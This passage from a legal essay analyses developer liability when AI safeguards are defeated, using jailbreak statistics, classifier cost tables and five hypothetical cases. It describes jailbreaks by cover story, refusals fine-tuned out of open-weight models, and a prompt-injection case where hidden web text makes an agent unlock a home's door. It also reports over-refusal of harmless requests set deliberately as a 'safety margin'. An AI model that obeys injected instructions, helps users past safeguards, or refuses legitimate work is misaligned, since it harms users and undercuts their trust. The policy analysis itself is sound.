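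That is roughly a fortyfold increase, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts. But both attacks succeeded, and AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. It also cautions that when a model does answer, the answer may still be inaccurate or unusable by a novice.

Cunningham and colleagues measured resistance by paying testers to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted a breach as high-risk if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

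| Design | Attempts | High-risk breaches | Computing cost (first design = 100) | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| A cheap classifier, then a better one for suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then probe and classifier combined for suspicious cases | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

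The compute savings in the last two rows come from giving most conversations only a lightweight check. In the final design, the probe checked all traffic and sent about 5.5 percent of it to the classifier, which uses more compute.

The fall in cost is much better established than the gain in strength. The fourth design was breached once in 198,000 attempts, but this does not prove it is stronger, because the third design's breach rate would have produced one or two breaches in as many attempts, and even the first design's rate only about four. The researchers also changed the questions and payments between some of the tests. A careful expert witness could say that the newest design resists attack about as well as the one before it, at an eighth of the cost.

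No paid tester found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two designs. Experts outside the payment programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Measurements in expert hours can therefore go out of date quickly, and a safeguard's seven hours of resistance in 2025 is weak evidence of how well it would hold a year later.

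### Repair after a breach

A developer can repair a hosted model for all its users at once. Anthropic had to do so in June 2026, days after releasing Claude Fable 5. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

The first reported jailbreak came shortly after the launch, when a hacker claimed to have broken the safeguards. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Amazon researchers then got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code to demonstrate an exploit. On June 12, after learning of Amazon's report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

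Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, a newly trained classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Users did not have to install anything, whereas Kia and Hyundai owners have to get a protector fitted to each car. However, the new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming.

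Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what its model had done in the breach. Several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. A developer could use evidence like this to argue that an attacker would have succeeded without its model. But the developer would have to show this for the particular attack, and in this case Anthropic was judging its own product.

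With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic is drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks in cybersecurity. In the draft that Anthropic published, the score depends on:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort and skill it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker could obtain it

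A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools can do gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been rated severe, but one that did so now would score zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

The last two questions, like the FDA's test for medicine seals, would help a court decide whether a safeguard failed against an ordinary user or only against an expert. But the scale is meant to help developers choose what to repair first, and a jailbreak with a low score could still hurt somebody.

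Anthropic says it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and the FDA said the same about making packaging tamper-proof. It is therefore useful to compare safeguards of different strengths, which requires knowing the drawbacks of the stronger ones.

### The cost in computing and wrong refusals

The first Constitutional Classifiers added 23 percent to the computing needed to run the model and refused 0.38 percent of ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues say this limited their practical use. The newest design needs 3.5 percent as much computing as the two-classifier system in the table. If that system also added about 23 percent, the newest adds less than 1 percent. In a month-long trial on real traffic in December 2025, the newest design flagged one request in 2,000.

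Those figures are for weapons of mass destruction, a subject few people ask about for ordinary reasons. Cybersecurity is harder because people need the same skill to find a security flaw whether they want to fix it or exploit it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards triggered on average in less than 5 percent of sessions at launch, counting all subjects. That figure is an upper limit, and a session can contain many requests, so it is not directly comparable with the one in 2,000.

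Anthropic deliberately accepted more wrong refusals with Fable 5 than in its earlier launches. It set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak slightly past the boundary would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this buffer a "safety margin". When a classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. A wrong refusal therefore does less harm, because the user still gets an answer, though a weaker one.

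The margin was still noticeable in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, states that the new safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch but were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less capable model. paddo (2026) calculates from Anthropic's figures, in the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, that the cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by about five points on a programming test unrelated to cybersecurity. The post also reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's attack tests ran on the fallback model. If so, substituting the fallback model's answer carries its own risk, which should be counted among the safeguard's drawbacks.

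A developer can greatly reduce the burden of refusals on legitimate users after launch, as Anthropic did in biology. It knew that Fable 5 would block many legitimate biologists and accepted this because misuse could be catastrophic. By August 2026 it had cut the biology blocks by about 85 percent while still barring work such as virology and toxicology, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. If the narrower safeguard protects as well as the old one, most of the original blocks hindered users without adding protection. A developer could also cite the episode as evidence that it needs experience with real users before it can judge accurately which requests to block.

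Another way to reduce wrong refusals is to check who is asking. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organizations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the version with looser safeguards. This also gives them less reason to look for a jailbreak. Under the ISO standard on machine interlocks, designers should likewise start by removing the motive to defeat an interlock.

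### A worked example with invented numbers

The risk-utility test would weigh these costs against the harm prevented. Suppose a developer answers a billion requests a year at one cent each, or $10 million in total. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that somebody will get past its existing safeguards and use the model in an attack causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is then $10 million a year. Finally, assume that an extra classifier would prevent 40 percent of that harm and that each wrong refusal costs a user $2 in lost time.

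These numbers are all invented, but the table also includes real refusal rates from the first and newest Constitutional Classifiers, and counts every refusal as wrong. It uses the first system's figure of 23 percent extra computing, and an assumed 1 percent for the newest.

| Yearly amount | Older classifier | Newer classifier |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extra computing | $2.3 million | $0.1 million |
| Wrong refusals | $7.6 million | $1.0 million |
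| Total cost | $9.9 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected harm prevented | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |

On these assumptions, whether a developer could reasonably leave out a safeguard depends on the date. A developer could reasonably have left out the older classifier in early 2025, but not the newer one a year later.

Wrong refusals make up most of the cost in both columns. A plaintiff who proved only that the computing was cheap would omit this larger cost, which falls on users who are not in court. But the developer can reduce it. If a fallback model cut the loss from each wrong refusal to 50 cents, the older classifier would cost $4.2 million and come close to breaking even.

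The least reliable number is the chance of an attack. If it is 1 in 100,000, the classifier would prevent only $400,000 of expected harm, and even the newer classifier would fail the test. Experiments on safeguards cannot show which figure is right. Courts could estimate the chance of fraud or harassment more reliably, because there are enough cases to count.

The newer classifier is worth having on these numbers, but it stops only 40 percent of attackers, so an individual victim would still face the same problem with causation that Fred Brown did.

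### Differences between developers and subjects

AISI found that some recent systems could be defeated with basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak. More capable models were not reliably better protected. In one public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in the systems' resistance to attack. AISI attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to how much effort and money a company puts into them.

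This is probably the most useful finding for a plaintiff. The cities suing Hyundai and Kia could point to immobilisers in competitors' cars, and a person hurt by a weakly protected model could point to a competitor's model whose safeguards took hours to defeat. AISI does not name the systems it compares, so the plaintiff would have to commission tests or obtain the developer's own results during the lawsuit.

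The comparison has to cover the same subject, because a model can be well defended in one area and poorly in another. AISI usually found safeguards outside biology much easier to get past. This is partly because companies build some classifiers for a single subject, and partly because a subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying people. Conversations about suicide are much harder to block, since many people who raise the subject need an answer. The Raines could not simply cite a weapons classifier's one-in-2,000 refusal rate as proof that a firm self-harm safeguard would have inconvenienced users as little.

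AISI also found that, even within well-defended subjects, a model answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak. In such a case, a developer cannot say that the user defeated the safeguard.

### Open-weight models

Most of these protections depend on the developer running the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the developer sees no conversations and has no accounts to ban. The developer can supply a classifier with the model, but users can leave it off. AISI notes that cheap, basic techniques can remove the trained refusals. A developer that learns of a weakness cannot repair the copies people already have.

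The victim is also worse off, because the person who defeated the safeguard may never be identified, leaving only the developer to sue. According to a summary by IISD, a sustainable development institute, the 2026 edition of the international report found that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to trace as well as to prevent.

Open-weight models also limit how long a hosted model's safeguards matter. In July 2026, AISI reported that two recent open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI still thinks strong safeguards on the leading models are worthwhile, because the delay gives defenders time to prepare. The gap also affects causation in court, because a jailbreak of a leading model gives an attacker capabilities unavailable elsewhere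 for perhaps half a year. After that, the developer can argue that an open-weight model would have done as well.

The main protection that can stay with an open-weight model after release is one the developer builds in beforehand. Filtering the training data aims to keep the model from learning dangerous material, so there is less for anyone to unlock. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that such filtering builds tamper-resistant safeguards into these models.

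AISI's assessments have been more cautious. In December 2025 it saw early evidence that removing harmful material from training data could block dangerous abilities while preserving harmless ones, but said it was unclear how precise and effective this would be in practice. In October 2026 it reported tests on open-weight protein models, which are specialised tools for biologists. Filtering was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Someone who has the missing data can train the model on it and restore some of what the developer left out.

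Filtering is still useful as a safer design despite that limit. Collecting specialised data and retraining a model takes more skill and money than removing a refusal, so filtering would probably stop some people whom a refusal would not. A plaintiff would need evidence of how many people it would stop and what legitimate biologists would lose. The developer also has to decide on filtering early, because it happens before the main training run and nobody can add it to a model that people have already downloaded.

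## Five ways of defeating an AI safeguard, judged by the precedents

No court appears to have decided whether a jailbreak excuses a model's developer, so the table's results for five invented cases are predictions based on the machine and packaging cases. "Survives" means only that the claim would probably reach a jury.

| Case | Closest precedent | New York | New Jersey | Michigan-type statute |
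|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a hosted chatbot past a refusal and is harmed | *Micallef* | Survives if the misuse was foreseeable | Survives, but his own fault may reduce or end the award | Probably fails if he knew the risk |
| A user does the same and harms a stranger | *Elsroth* | Probably fails | Uncertain | Survives if the developer should have known of that misuse |
| A business customer switches off a filter with the developer's own setting | *Lopez* | Survives | Survives | Survives |
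| Someone fine-tunes the refusals out of an open-weight model and hurts another person | *Robinson* and *Brown* | Fails | Probably fails on causation | No defence based on alteration, but the plaintiff still needs a safer design |
| A stranger's prompt injection turns an agent against its user | *Elsroth* | Depends on how crude the attack was | Probably survives | Probably survives |

The predictions assume that the court treats the model as a product. If it does not, the injured person can still sue for negligence. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes negligence as the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

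### A user who talks his way past a refusal

A man asks a chatbot whether he can mix two medicines to get high, and it refuses. He says he is a pharmacist, gets an answer, takes the pills and ends up in hospital. If his story counts as altering the product, *Robinson* would probably defeat his claim in New York. If it counts as misuse, *Micallef* would apply, and the court would ask whether the developer could have foreseen that misuse.

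The developer can reasonably argue that he altered the model. Everything in a conversation affects the next reply, so a model that has processed the pharmacist story behaves differently from one that has not. A memory feature can carry the change into later conversations. The developer could also rely on the word "bypassing" in *Robinson* and on North Carolina's broad definition of an alteration.

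People buy a chatbot so that it will respond to what they type, and typing doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. If typing counted as alteration, every customer would be altering the product, including one who asked for a recipe. A court that separates alteration from misuse should therefore treat a jailbreak prompt as misuse.

A similar problem arises in European law when a business customizes somebody else's model. In *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2026), Hacker and Holweg propose treating the change as substantial if it used at least a third of the computing used to train the original, or if a structured check of the likely consequences reveals a major new risk. They treat ordinary prompting as the slightest form of customization. A system prompt, the standing instructions a business gives a model, is normally insubstantial too, but it can become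 substantial if, for example, it tells the model to produce hate speech.

Under this approach, words alone can count as a substantial change, even if the model's weights stay the same. But the test is for deciding when a business takes over the original provider's duties. Whether a private user who gave the model a cover story loses his claim is a different question.

*Micallef* is an imperfect match in other ways. The printer reached into his press as printers usually did, at a spot with no guard, whereas the man with the pills lied to get past a safeguard. A machine guard can also keep out every hand, but the answer that hurt this man would have been useful to a real pharmacist.

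Ramakrishnan uses a similar example to argue against strict liability. A developer that had to pay whenever somebody misused information about doses would make its model refuse more often than is good for the public. Under a negligence rule, it would pay only if providing the information was unjustified, so the plaintiff would have to propose a better response, such as explaining the danger without giving doses, and show that this response would have served honest users nearly as well.

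His lie also counts against him because it suggests he knew he was taking a risk, though perhaps not how large it was. In Michigan such knowledge could end the claim, and in New Jersey he would lack the protection *Suter* gives to factory workers.

### When a weak refusal is itself the defect

Even if a New York court called the lie an alteration, the man could rely on *Hoover* to argue that the refusal, like the digger's plastic shield, was too weak from the start. A refusal that a user can get past by rewording the question once gives little protection, and a developer that never tried rewording the question skipped an obvious test, as the shield's makers did.

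The developer can reply that the farmer in *Hoover* wanted his shield to work, but this man wanted the refusal to fail, so he is more like the employee in *Khusenov* who cut off a meat grinder's guard. Every refusal fails against somebody, and if each failure proved a defect, Judge Smith would have been right that *Robinson* had become meaningless.

The effort needed to defeat a safeguard is one way to judge how weak it was. The employee in *Khusenov* needed an angle grinder and at least ten minutes, so the guard's removal is little evidence that it was weak. An AI refusal that a user can defeat with one false sentence is much easier to criticize.

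The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures published in July 2026, would also have courts consider safeguards when deciding whether an AI model was defective, including whether its refusals and filters were "reasonably robust" against foreseeable circumvention such as jailbreaking, prompt injection and fine-tuning. The bill does not specify how many hours of attack a safeguard must withstand, but its standard is much less demanding than the Raines' request for refusals "that cannot be circumvented".

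### A user who harms a stranger

Suppose a hacker disguises a request as homework and gets a chatbot to write code that disables a hospital's computers. A patient's scan comes too late, and the delay causes brain damage. The developer would cite *Elsroth* to argue that it has no duty to prevent other people's crimes. A New York trial court might well agree, because the state's highest court never answered the question about Hyundai and Kia.

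In New Jersey, the patient could argue under *Brown* that the attack was foreseeable, but might still lose on fairness, as the Port Authority did in its suit over the fertilizer bomb. Under Michigan's rule, the patient would have to show that the developer knew or should have known of this particular misuse.

Unlike Diane Elsroth, the patient never dealt with the product, and in that respect the case is closer to the handgun cases. It differs from them because a gun that fires has worked as designed, whereas this developer had trained its model to refuse such requests. The refusal was partly meant to stop wrongdoers, like Boeing's cockpit doors in the September 11 litigation.

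The choice of test matters here too. Ramakrishnan warns that a court applying the consumer expectations test may look only at what the product's user expected. The user here is the hacker, who got what he wanted, so the court might find that the product met expectations even though the patient is the one suing.

A developer should not have to pay for every crime that its model makes easier. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches a beginner enough programming to break into a cryptocurrency wallet, and thinks it implausible that the developer should pay just for releasing the model. That seems right, since the same lessons help every honest student. The hospital case is harder for the developer because it had already decided that its model should not write such code.

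A more radical position would make the manufacturer pay even for deliberate misuse. Wentworth argues in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, an online forum post, that some users of any popular product will misuse it, and that only the designer can reduce the total amount of misuse. He adds that liability is not a ban, because a company whose product is worth more than the harm it causes can pay for the harm and raise its price.

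One commenter objected that mistakes and malice are different. A design that prevents mistakes saves millions of people from having to be constantly careful, but it takes no effort for a user to refrain from attacking a hospital, and an attacker can adapt to whatever the designer does. Wentworth replied that the maker could pay the victim and then sue the wrongdoer. If the hacker had no money, the patient would still be paid, but the developer would bear the whole loss. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer has a reason to withhold an ability if it bears all the costs while other people enjoy most of the benefits.

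#### Published jailbreaks

If the hacker copied the homework disguise from a popular video, the patient would argue that the video proves the trick was foreseeable, since the developer only had to watch it. Under *Brown*, it would not matter whether anyone at the company had watched it.

The developer might answer with Justice Schreiber's objection in *Brown* that almost any human act is foreseeable. All developers know that some jailbreak will work, so that knowledge cannot distinguish careful companies from careless ones. But a published jailbreak gives developers something specific to fix.

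Besides foreseeability, the patient must show that the developer had time to respond and could have blocked the disguise without also refusing too many real students. The claim is much weaker if the attack came the day after publication than if it came six months later.

The developer will also say that the hacker would have found another jailbreak, much as Fred Brown's employer would probably have got past an unusual screw thread. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax the proof of causation when the evidence of carelessness is strong. In a 1962 case he cites, a ship's captain did not search for a crewman who had fallen overboard and had last been seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man, but the court still awarded full damages. Evidence that the developer had ignored the video for months might persuade a court to relax the proof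 of causation for the patient too.

One drawback of relying on what developers know is that a company that pays outsiders to find jailbreaks also creates a record of what it could have foreseen. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits discourages such investigations. The Future of Life Institute's bill partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep test results and incident reports for at least six years. If they cannot produce these records, a court may assume the contents were unfavorable to them. Doing no tests would not protect a company either, because the court would consider whether its testing was adequate.

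### A customer who uses the developer's own switch

A toy company builds a talking bear on a hosted model. The filter for dangerous activities keeps blocking adventure stories, so the company switches it off in a settings menu that the developer supplied. The bear then explains to a child how to make a campfire, and the child is badly burned.

This is close to *Lopez*, the case of the forklift with the removable guard. The developer can hardly argue that the change was an unauthorized modification or that it could not have foreseen anyone using the menu. The claim should therefore survive under all three states' rules, though the child must still show that a safer arrangement was feasible.

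The developer has good reason to offer the switch, because a poison control centre or a crime novelist may need the filter off. It can also argue that the toy company knew its customers were children. Ramakrishnan describes a university that takes a developer's model, carelessly fine-tunes it to diagnose rare diseases and harms a patient. He thinks no court would hold the developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to expect the university to be careless. Courts have similarly hesitated to hold suppliers of sound parts liable when another company builds a defective product from those parts.

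Sharkey, however, quotes California's highest court, which reasoned that suppliers of parts can also be liable because they may be in the best position to make the product safe. A developer whose filter is too blunt for children's stories has arguably supplied a defective part. It could have offered a milder filter for children or asked what the customer was building before unlocking the switch.

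A developer that hosts its model can also see which customers have turned the filter off, whereas Clark, the forklift's maker, could not see what happened in the warehouse after the sale. If the developer knew that this customer made toys, the child could use the negligent entrustment theory in Judge Fuchsberg's dissent in *Robinson*.

The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer and the toy company jointly and severally liable if the model was defective and both helped cause the injury. The child could then collect the whole award from either, which matters if the toy company is bankrupt. The bill would also cancel any contract term that made the toy company cover the developer's liability.

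### Refusals stripped from an open-weight model

A man downloads an open-weight model, fine-tunes the refusals out of it and uses it to plan an attack that injures a passer-by. He altered the model after it left the developer's hands. If the refusals worked when the developer released it, the passer-by's claim against the developer should fail in New York under *Robinson*, however predictable the man's conduct was.

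The passer-by could invoke the *Lopez* exception, since developers publish weights partly so that people can change them. But letting people adapt a model to medical records doesn't permit them to remove its refusals, especially if the licence forbids it. The exception fits better if the developer also publishes a version without refusals, or instructions for removing them.

Courts in New Jersey and Michigan would consider foreseeability, which should be easy to prove because cheap methods of removing refusals are widely known. Identifying a safer design would be harder. Ramakrishnan reports that research on stronger safeguards for open models has not yet succeeded and may never succeed. Filtering the training data may be the best candidate, but the passer-by would have to show that it would probably have stopped this attacker, and Brown lost on that kind of question.

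The passer-by could instead argue that the developer should have hosted the model and kept the weights private. This resembles the argument for caplets in *Elsroth*, because hosting would have offered the same capabilities in a form that was harder to tamper with. The developer would answer that openness is part of what makes the model useful, since independent researchers can inspect its internals and customers do not have to depend on a few large companies. Keeping the weights private may make the model useless to a researcher, even though it matters little to someone who only wants a chatbot.

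The comparison with *Robinson* is weaker when it comes to the scale of the danger. Cutting the gate at the bead factory endangered the people who worked at one machine, whereas a person who removes a model's refusals can post the modified model online, where thousands of others can copy it.

Product liability might not apply to the release, because it covers only sales and other commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks it arguably applies to a company that gives away a model for commercial advantage, but almost certainly not to one with no commercial motive. Negligence could apply to either company.

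#### Two definitions of a substantial change

The Future of Life Institute's bill normally treats the developer as the manufacturer but makes an exception for a "substantial alteration". The developer must prove that someone else made the alteration, that it materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen "at the time of release or last update", and that it was the proximate cause of the harm.

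The definition excludes routine fine-tuning and any modification that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable". Developers who publish weights know that people can fine-tune away the refusals, so the exception would almost never cover the attacker's change. The bill is the opposite of *Robinson* on this point. The passer-by would still have to prove that the model was defective, but the court would consider how well the refusals resisted fine-tuning. With current methods, that factor would count against most developers of the open-weight models that the bill covers.

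The European Union's revised product liability directive, which member states must write into national law by December 2026, can instead shift responsibility to the person who modifies a product. According to Hacker and Holweg, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it on the market becomes a manufacturer. They would normally count changing a model's weights to remove its refusals as substantial, even if it took little computing. A person who sold the modified model could therefore be liable as its manufacturer. The attacker who kept it on his own computer would not be a manufacturer, but the passer-by could sue him under ordinary tort law.

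Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing responsibility by testing the original model. If it does not produce the harmful output at a statistically significant rate, only the person who modified it should be liable. This works well when a bank's fine-tuning introduces mistakes, but badly when someone strips out a model's refusals, because the original model was already able to help with an attack and passes the test only because its refusals are in place. Hacker and Holweg accept elsewhere that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration, and that should matter more than the test in a case like this.

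### A stranger who turns an agent against its user

A woman asks an AI agent, a model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions, to find her a plumber. The agent also controls the locks in her home. One plumbing website contains hidden text instructing any AI system to unlock the front door at midnight. The agent unlocks the door at midnight, and a burglar comes in and injures her.

Her position resembles Diane Elsroth's. If a New York court followed the broad version of Judge Goettel's ruling, the developer would owe her no duty to stop the crime. Under the narrower version, the result would depend on how difficult the attack was. If the attack was plain text that any amateur could hide on a website, the agent's protection would look like the carton that was "simply glued shut".

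New Jersey and Michigan should be more favourable to her, because developers know that strangers plant such instructions. The developer has no defence based on her own conduct.

*Elsroth* is an imperfect precedent for the developer because McNeil no longer controlled the bottle when somebody poisoned it. If the agent runs on the developer's computers, the attack happens inside a system the developer still controls. A shopper can also look for a broken seal, while this woman had no reason to look for hidden text on a page the agent was reading for her.

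She can also propose a specific alternative by arguing that the agent could have asked her before it unlocked a door. John Elsroth's lawyer failed to propose one for the packaging. The Future of Life Institute's bill lists approval for each action among the controls a court may consider for models that work interactively under human direction. People who have to approve every minor step may stop reading the questions, so the argument is strongest for rare and dangerous actions, such as opening the front door at midnight, where a question would annoy very few users.

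Her claim would be weaker if the hidden text had made the agent send $3,000 to a thief. Negligence law usually protects people from physical injury and damage to property, and only in narrow circumstances from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan calls such gaps a "remedial black hole". He proposes that developers should have a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them.

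Prompt injection does not fit that proposal well, because a human assistant who sends money in response to a convincing forged letter has usually committed no crime. Ramakrishnan's alternative, a duty based on clear expectations of safety, fits better, since people don't expect an agent to follow instructions it finds on a plumber's website.

California already bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted on its own, but the developer could still blame the person who planted the text.

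### A hosted model has no single date of sale

New York and New Jersey courts judge a machine as it was when it left its maker. That moment is hard to identify for a hosted model, because the developer may have changed the model, its instructions or its filters since the previous day.

Suppose a developer releases a model on January 10, somebody publishes a jailbreak on March 1, and a user uses it to hurt someone on April 15. If the court judges the model as of January 10, the developer may not have had reason to foresee the jailbreak, since nobody had published it yet. If the court judges the model as of April 15, the developer had 45 days to respond.

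Developers can fairly argue that the earlier date protects them from being judged in hindsight and lets them estimate their liability before release. If every reply counted as a new sale, an improvement in safeguards anywhere could make an older model defective, and companies might withdraw cheap models that customers still depend on.

But the main reason to judge a machine as of its sale is that the maker then loses control of it. The developer of a hosted model keeps that control, as Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 showed. A fairer rule would judge the developer by what it knew or should have known when the model gave the harmful reply, and allow a reasonable time for repairs. Having done nothing would then be much harder for a developer to defend on April 15 than on March 2.

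Existing law gives some support for continuing duties. Sharkey cites the duty to warn of dangers discovered after a sale and concludes that AI developers cannot test a model before launch and ignore what happens afterward. But the patient in the hospital case needed a repair rather than a warning, and a warning would do little about a jailbreak because the person using it wants the safeguard to fail.

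In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to take reasonable steps against defamatory search suggestions once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle applies to language models. They also note that, under the revised European product liability directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the product went on the market if the defect came from a substantial modification within its control.

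The Future of Life Institute's bill uses the model's "last update" as the date for judging whether a developer should have foreseen an alteration. This fits hosted models better than a fixed release date, but a developer could keep that date earlier by not updating its model. Other parts of the bill reduce this problem. A court would also consider how the developer maintained the model and responded to incidents, so leaving a known jailbreak unfixed could still make the model defective.

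### Products liability or negligence

Sharkey prefers to treat AI as a product and to hold whoever could have avoided the harm most cheaply responsible. In one of her examples, a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver sued Lyft, claiming that the app's design made drivers take their eyes off the road. A Florida court allowed a product claim, partly because Lyft was in the best position to control that risk. By the same reasoning, the developer should usually be held responsible for the agent that unlocked the door. The case of the talking bear is harder, because the toy company could also have prevented the injury cheaply.

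Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, because much of what keeps a hosted model safe is not part of its design. For example, software may flag suspicious accounts for employees to review. The developer needs more or fewer employees depending on how good the software is, and a jury that considers only the product's design might overlook an understaffed team. This is a good objection to using products liability alone. Plaintiffs can often bring both claims, although he thinks the jury instructions on design could still distract jurors.

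Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction" rule to help plaintiffs prove negligence. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, such as encouraging a user to commit suicide, the plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. He argues that such evidence may be hard to get because many of the best experts have worked for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to models.

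The effect on jailbreak cases would depend on how malfunction is defined. Ramakrishnan considers one definition that covers behaviour contrary to the developer's own specific intentions. Most successful jailbreaks would qualify, so even cases involving very skilled attacks would go to a jury. A definition based on clear expectations of safety would cover fewer cases. It would help the woman whose agent unlocked her door but not the false pharmacist, who could hardly object that the chatbot accepted his own false claim.

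Legislatures could change these results. The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would create a federal right to sue AI developers based on product liability principles. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for certain catastrophes if the developer left out a precaution that a comparable company used and that precaution would plausibly have prevented the harm. Courts could apply this rule fairly easily because they could compare the developer's safeguards with a competitor's. But a company that adopted an expensive and useless precaution could then pressure its rivals to copy it, so courts would still need evidence that the precaution worked.
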